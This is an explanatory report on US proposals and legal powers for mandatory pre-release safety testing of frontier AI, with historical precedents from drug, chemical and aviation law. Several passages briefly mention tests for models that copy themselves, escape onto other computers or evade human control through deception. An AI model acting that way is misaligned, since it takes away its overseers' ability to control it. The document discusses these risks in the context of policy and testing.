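# Federal mandates for pre-release safety testing of frontier AI in the United States

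## What a testing mandate would require and who could impose it

US companies that build the most advanced AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some let federal agencies test them as well. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires them to do either or to get clearance before release. Proposals to change that differ widely in what they would require of developers, and current law provides few of the powers needed to carry them out.

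A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators decide which models a law covers by the computing power used in training, what the model can do, or the size of the developer. Pre-release testing measures a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards before outsiders may use it. Much of this testing consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can help someone do serious harm, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, or can act outside human control. If the results are bad, the developer may withhold the model or choose a controlled release, which gives selected users early or exclusive access.

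A testing mandate is a legal duty to have a model tested before release, with penalties for refusal. It differs from licensing, under which a developer may not release a model, or in some versions even train it, until a public body approves. A testing mandate could leave the decision to release with the company.

### The range of possible rules

| Rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it chooses whether to test and whom to let in |
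| Published safety plan | Publish a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, and follow it |
| Reporting of results | Tell a government body what its own tests found |
| Compulsory access | Give government testers the model before release |
| Compulsory tests with a pass standard | Have the model tested, and fix or withhold it if it fails |
| Licensing | Get a public body's approval before release or training |
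| Emergency power | Restrict or withdraw a model when officials order it |

Under a mandate that goes no further than compulsory access, the developer still decides whether to release a model. A pass standard and a licence both limit that choice. A model that meets a pass standard can be released without further permission, but a model that needs a licence can't be released until the agency grants one, so inaction by the agency has the same effect as a refusal. Under an emergency power, the model stays available unless officials act. That power doesn't depend on prior testing, so a law could let officials shut off a model without requiring any tests.

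Members of Congress have proposed different options from this range. A House bill of June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A month later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described another bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Some drafts rely instead on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty would not have to require any particular test, but a company that had skipped testing would struggle to show a court that it had acted reasonably.

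### Federal bodies and what they can do

Most of the federal bodies with the expertise to test frontier models have no power to require testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate AI developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, Google and Microsoft were among the firms that agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes.

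The White House has put the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, in the lead on cyber capabilities. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses a classified benchmarking process to decide how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST's director is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI. The NSA cannot require developers to share such a model, but they may choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of wider release.

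The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives, but these bind civilian federal agencies, not private developers. The Energy Department matters because its national laboratories hold much of the country's nuclear-weapons expertise. Outside testers cannot easily check whether a model reveals nuclear secrets that they are not legally allowed to see. The department too can access a company's model only if the company agrees.

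That leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export bureau. BIS took two frontier models off the market in June 2026, although it is not a testing body.

### How far export controls stretch

Under the June order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not remove powers that officials hold under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

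On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

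Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS privately tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence, with immediate effect and without public notice or comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee this letter also required no review by other agencies. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* judged that the tool was familiar but had never been used this broadly.

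Commerce cited two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it worldwide.

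It is also doubtful that a person who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Under the export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it treated remote use of cloud software as outside its jurisdiction.

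Commerce would probably reply that a rival can use distillation, asking a model enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, so enough access amounts to a transfer. But the rules already leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal framework at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology to include "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might fit that definition. But the letter covered every conversation, and this argument applies only to certain dangerous answers. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over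 remote access, presumably because members thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Even if a court accepted Commerce's reading, export law would be a poor substitute for a testing law. It contains no test for AI models and no standard for passing one. Its restrictions concern foreigners, so a developer able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans throughout. The power may matter more as a threat. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the June order's review is now that a developer has seen what Commerce can do. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, another developer agreed to the government's request to release its new models first to a small group of partners, though no law required it to.

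### Other powers the President might try

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for the sake of national defence. Title I covers priority for government contracts where the President "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the President must also find that the material is "scarce and critical", and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions suit steel or vaccines, but a model that its developer can copy at will is not obviously scarce. Nor does the power to make a company supply the government include the power to stop it selling to everyone else. The Act was in the news in February 2026 over a demand to supply the government, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic about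 government use of its models (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

Another part of the Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer it. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to require developers to report test results, which is about the strongest requirement it comfortably supports. The Act is also a weak basis for a permanent rule because it expires unless Congress extends it. Congress moved the expiry date from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. September's stopgap funding law then moved it to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

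Emergency economic powers are no better suited to a testing mandate. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), a President who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad may "regulate" or "prohibit" transactions involving "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". An American company's release of a model to American users generally involves no such property. The Act does reach further than export law in one respect, since the Treasury already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has also barred its use against "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, the Act is an even weaker basis for the Anthropic restrictions than the one Commerce chose.

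The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company that published a safety plan and then ignored it might well be deceiving its customers. Unfairness is harder to use because the FTC must show "substantial injury to consumers" that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid may never have been the developer's customers. The FTC also works mainly case by case, after a company has done something wrong, whereas a testing mandate would apply before release.

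The government has more freedom to require testing when it is the buyer, because it can make testing a condition of its own contracts. The consultancy EY thinks mandatory preclearance would probably require legislation, except in procurement.

### Why a general approval rule would probably need a new statute

Two recent lines of Supreme Court decisions make it risky to build a licensing system out of these older statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the forty-year practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though an agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently. This weakens Commerce's position on remote access, because three of its earlier opinions took the opposite view.

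The other strand is the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that an agency claiming a power of great "economic and political significance" must point to "clear congressional authorization", and that judges are especially wary when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old law. In the tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for them that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and still applies even though tariffs involve foreign affairs, but that part of the opinion does not bind lower courts. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the statute's text in the ordinary way.

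A rule that no frontier model may go on sale without federal approval would be hard to defend under either approach. None of the statutes above provides for approving AI models for domestic release, and the claimed power would cover a whole industry. A narrower measure, such as restricting foreign access to one dangerous model, stands a better chance. Export control is already a licensing system, and the tariff ruling relied heavily on the Constitution's special treatment of taxation, which such a restriction would not involve. Rozenshtein found the Anthropic letter defensible in principle, but concluded that Congress must supply the standards and the process if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Under the same case law, if Congress wants an agency to decide which models need tests and what counts as passing, it should grant that discretion explicitly.

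### State law and preemption

A federal statute would also have to settle what happens to state AI laws. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Congress can do this expressly, and courts can infer preemption where a state rule conflicts with a federal one or where Congress has taken over a whole field. A President cannot preempt state law without authority from a statute. Federal law may allow states to impose stricter requirements (a floor) or prohibit them from doing so (a ceiling).

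Congress could preempt state laws without imposing a federal testing mandate. If it put little in their place, developers would have fewer obligations than before. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Senate negotiators later paired preemption with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

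### What a bill has to get through

A bill normally goes first to a committee, and most go no further. At a markup, members debate and amend the text, then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The Senate Commerce Committee handles much of that chamber's AI legislation. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, proposed a federal testing role in October 2026. Strong committee support does not guarantee passage. A House committee approved changes to the Defense Production Act by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

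The House can pass a bill by simple majority once its leaders schedule a vote. The Senate can pass one quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Otherwise, supporters generally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a final vote. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a testing mandate would need votes from both. A budget procedure called reconciliation avoids the 60-vote threshold, but Senate rules limit it to spending, taxes and debt.

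Both chambers must then pass identical text and send it to the President. If he vetoes it, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

Sponsors of a bill that cannot pass alone often try to attach it to one that must pass. The September stopgap, for example, funded the government and also extended the Defense Production Act, a cybersecurity information-sharing law and several trade programmes, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48. Any AI bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

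## 1938–2020: how Congress came to require testing before sale in other industries

Congress has passed laws requiring companies in other industries to show that their products are safe before selling them. For drugs, the best-documented case, deaths and injuries came before both major laws, but each time Congress was already considering a bill and an agency already knew what powers it wanted. The usual explanation, that a disaster forces lawmakers to act, is therefore partly right for drugs.

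### Drugs: from a waiting period to approval

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs already on the market. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist often called the law's father, expected offenders to comply once chemists explained the violation (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*). The law required no testing, and a company could legally sell a lethal drug if its label was accurate.

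In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced a bill to replace the existing food and drug law, written mainly by staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its parent, the Agriculture Department. Congress took five years to pass a version of it. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor who helped write the bill, describes resistance from drug, food and cosmetics makers and from newspapers that feared losing advertising. Lawmakers also disagreed over which agency should police health-related advertising. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving that power to the FDA, because most members wanted to leave it to the Federal Trade Commission, and the bill died with that Congress. No version up to then had required testing before sale.

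In autumn 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Massengill checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The elixir killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

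Selling Massengill's elixir was legal. The FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. The FDA was using a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June 2026. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, recovering more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

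Copeland then introduced a short bill that barred the sale of a new drug unless officials had found it "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. But the text that became law on 25 June came from the House. It required a maker to file an application with full reports of its safety investigations, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show the drug to be safe. If they did nothing, it took effect after 60 days, a period they could extend to 180.

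Under a waiting period, the company must hand over evidence before selling a product, but the product goes on sale by default if the agency is slow, short of staff or inattentive. If the law requires affirmative approval instead, the product stays off the market until the agency says yes.

The thalidomide case showed how much the waiting period depended on one alert official. On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular abroad that doctors also gave for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research and returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell pressed her and went to her superiors, as FDA historian John Swann recounts in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Late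 in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide and about 17 in the United States.

Some of the American cases arose because the 1938 law let companies supply unapproved drugs to experts for experimental use. Merrell sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to nearly 20,000 patients. According to Clarke, in *50 Years*, drug makers regularly sent doctors new medicines to "try them out" on patients.

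Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mostly over prices. Manufacturers, the American Medical Association and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats opposed the resulting bill, and the White House did not support it. The American press had barely covered thalidomide until Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page in July 1962. Kefauver then added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both chambers unanimously passed the bill, without its price controls, on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

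The Drug Amendments of 1962 barred the sale of any new drug without an approved application. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and a drug was no longer cleared automatically if the agency missed that deadline. Officials could demand animal tests before human trials began, and could suspend an approval at once if they found an "imminent hazard" to public health.

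Companies also had to prove that a drug worked. That requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings and had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. When the FDA reviewed the new drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

Requiring approval could delay new drugs. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a regulator who is uneasy about a new product tends to delay it, and critics complained for two decades that Americans got new medicines later than people elsewhere. The complaints eased after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees to support reviews and the FDA committed to review targets.

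### Chemicals: a deadline with little to review

Congress went back to a waiting period in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days ahead. If the EPA took no action in that time, production could begin, according to Bloomberg Environment.

This was much weaker than the 1938 drug rule because companies generally did not have to test their chemicals. In 2009 Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that 85 percent of the notices contained no health or safety test data. The EPA could ask for more but seldom did, and it mostly estimated toxicity by comparing a chemical with others of similar structure. In 1994 GAO had found that the reviews were prompt but did not ensure that the EPA fully assessed the risks.

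The 2016 amendment requires the EPA to make a finding on a chemical's risk before production starts. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can begin before the 90 days are up. If the EPA has too little information to judge, it must issue an order banning or limiting the chemical as far as safety requires. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but under the U.S. Code it must still make a decision, and the company has to wait for it.

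Among reviews of new chemicals completed from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10 percent of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays, and some complained that the delays favoured older chemicals already on the market. The sample was not representative, but slow reviews would plausibly favour existing products in any industry.

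No single disaster prompted the 2016 amendment, which the House passed 403 to 12. Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, attribute it partly to long-standing concerns about the EPA's ability to do its job. Chemical makers accepted a tougher federal review partly because the amendment also limited the states' power to set their own rules, a trade that some AI bills now offer.

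### Cars and aircraft: relying on the manufacturer

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government sets safety standards and car makers certify that each vehicle meets them, without needing approval before sale. Regulators later buy and test some cars, and they can order a recall. Self-certification avoids delay, but it relies on standards that a company can test its own products against, such as how well brakes must perform. There is no comparable federal standard for frontier models.

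The 1966 Act also came without a sudden disaster, at a time when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Congress acted after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of the cars and General Motors was found to have hired detectives to investigate Nader. The company's president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966, and the Act became law that September.

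The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the work, reviewing tests and signing off on compliance on its behalf.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS, partly because information about it was scattered across Boeing's certification documents. The House Transportation Committee concluded in September 2020 that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety problems and failed to report them.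 It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging.

Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. It partly reversed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of a year-end spending law. The FAA must now individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Congress still allowed delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have done all that engineering work itself.

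### Do disasters produce regulation?

Political scientists call events like the elixir deaths "focusing events", a term John Kingdon used in 1984 for crises that push a problem onto the government's agenda. In Kingdon's theory, policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out solution and favourable politics come together, so a disaster alone is not enough. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or signal future harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and officials at almost the same time. He called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

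*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field. They are much less certain to produce a new law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings seldom change policy, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). That issue divides people sharply, and each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem.

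Some disasters have led to weaker laws, or to none. After the Bhopal gas leak in India killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American plants to report the hazardous chemicals they held, but not to get approval. Before 1937, dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people, and cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage, as the FDA's head pointed out at the time. Neither drug led to a testing law. Their victims were scattered over several years, whereas the people killed by the elixir died within weeks of each other. Similarly, the AI hacking incidents of 2026 had led to bills but no federal testing law by early December.

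The deaths more likely mattered because they made one new clause very hard to oppose, in a bill that was probably going to pass in some form, than mainly because they angered the public. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) observes that scholars commonly assume regulation follows tragedy because an outcry pushes politicians to act. But by Cavers's count, the 1938 bill made the front page of the New York Times only once in five years, and that was for a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Cavers was hardly neutral about the bill, but he had no obvious reason to understate public interest in it.

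Thalidomide drew far more attention, but only after Senator Kefauver's staff told reporters how close the drug had come to being sold in the United States and how Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had blocked it. Earlier wire-service and New York Times reports in 1962 had little effect. In 1937, the families of Elixir Sulfanilamide's victims had supplied the human detail. One mother wrote to President Roosevelt about hearing her daughter's "little voice screaming with pain".

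The FDA itself did a good deal to turn these events into law. It had sought support for new legislation in 1933 with an exhibit of harmful and useless products, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors", and it had provisions drafted when Congress wanted them. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's history of the agency, argues that its reputation for competence and vigilance became a source of power. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* says, less admiringly, that its officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Both descriptions fit what the agency did. CAISI has testing expertise but no comparable record, because it has never policed an industry.

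### How far the precedents fit AI

Developers may update an AI model every few weeks, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Under chemical law, the EPA can require a new review of an existing chemical by declaring a "significant new use," after considering how much that use would change people's exposure. An AI law could similarly require new tests when an update adds a dangerous ability or opens a model to many more users. Deciding which updates count would be difficult. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of a 1967 design, and Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight-control software more powerful late in development without key FAA staff understanding the change. An AI developer left to classify its own updates could likewise mistake a major change for a minor one.

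A more important difference is that AI models can be copied. The FDA could track down the elixir because it was in bottles and most sellers had records. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so correcting defects after sale, as regulators do with cars, would fail. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw than any drug, as Anthropic showed in June 2026, but withdrawal can't undo an attack that has already happened. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for models with public weights.

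A mandate that applied only when a model went on general sale would not cover a model already in controlled release to thousands of selected customers, just as the 1938 Act did not cover the 20,000 patients who received thalidomide in Merrell's trials.

The drug precedent applies least well to AI when it comes to the tests themselves. A few simple animal experiments would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, and the published literature already contained warnings about its solvent. AI evaluators have no comparably simple test that settles whether a model is safe. Delay also does more harm to an AI developer when a rival may overtake its model within months. The 30-day and 45-day windows proposed for AI in 2026 are shorter than any period Congress set for drugs or chemicals, but a short window won't protect anyone if developers can submit as little information as chemical makers did after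 1976.

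## 2023–2024: licensing proposals, company pledges and a reporting order

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new federal agency to license the most capable AI models. By the end of 2024, Congress had created no such agency and passed no testing law. Companies had instead made pledges, and President Biden had issued an order requiring developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

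### The call for a licence

The agency Altman proposed would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman (2023) was less firm in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which asked the government to "consider" some combination of "licensing or registration requirements", and registration might only tell officials that a model exists.

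Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any product reached 100 million people, in which the developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. IBM's Christina Montgomery instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, stricter where the risk was higher, and thought existing regulators could start at once. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules based on use would work for a general-purpose model, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She also couldn't picture a workable licensing scheme. Altman replied that licences were meant for far more powerful future systems, not the models available then.

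Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted a licence its smaller rivals could not afford. A high enough threshold would have exempted most of those rivals, but the licence would still have protected the leaders from any newcomer that grew large enough to compete. Altman later moved away from the idea. In May 2025 he told senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

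The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing framework in September 2023. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, and made testing before release one condition of a licence. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue the companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define some key elements before anyone could license AI firms. The framework, which was about a page long, did not define them. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but the two senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill. In September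 2025 they introduced a different bill, which focused on testing.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to put new models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The tests would cover a model's cyber capabilities and whether it could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, copy itself, or control physical equipment. The companies also pledged to publish reports on major new models, including the safety evaluations they had run.

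These promises covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied commitments about particular models only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, pointed out that this excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4. A company catching up with OpenAI could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and without breaking its promise.

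Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so the commitments could also apply to models from companies behind the frontier. Both versions still applied only to models that were more powerful "overall", so a model that was better than its predecessors only at designing viruses, for example, might not have been covered.

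The pledges didn't specify what a company should do if a model failed. They also didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted on the day. The White House called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

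*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, so the scores probably understate what they did. But outsiders had no other way to check, because the White House had set up no monitoring. The pledges outlasted Biden's executive order because nobody formally withdrew them.

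### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its hundred or so pages were instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 placed duties on private companies. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model".

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses, which made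 sense because users may find ways around them.

A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected those weights. It also had to report its red-team results and what it had done in response. Companies and others with very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of those clusters.

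Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the duty to report results covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order set no pass mark or waiting period and gave officials no power to stop a release, so a company that found something alarming had to tell the government but could release the model the same day.

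People often described the order as stronger than it was. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wrote in a paper that section 4.2 "imposes AI model testing and reporting requirements". The White House promised in its fact sheet that the measures would make AI systems safe before companies released them. The reporting requirement may have encouraged testing, because a developer with no test results to report would have looked careless. That was still weaker than the 1938 drug law, which required a company to investigate a drug's safety and then wait before selling it.

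The order probably stopped at reporting partly because it relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information. Critics objected that this stretched a law about defence supplies. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, replies that section 705 is very broadly worded, and that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that model weights, unlike advanced chips, are not scarce, though scarcity matters less when the government is only requesting information. No court ruled on this use of the Act, because nobody challenged the order before Trump revoked it.

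### Which models 10^26 operations would have caught

Officials can't know what a model is capable of before it is tested, so the order used training compute instead, meaning the total number of calculations used to train the model. Until Commerce set a better definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

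A common way to estimate training compute is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights when it came out in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold with the same model would have taken about 41 trillion tokens. The European Union's AI Act, which sets its main threshold at 10^25, did cover a model of this size.

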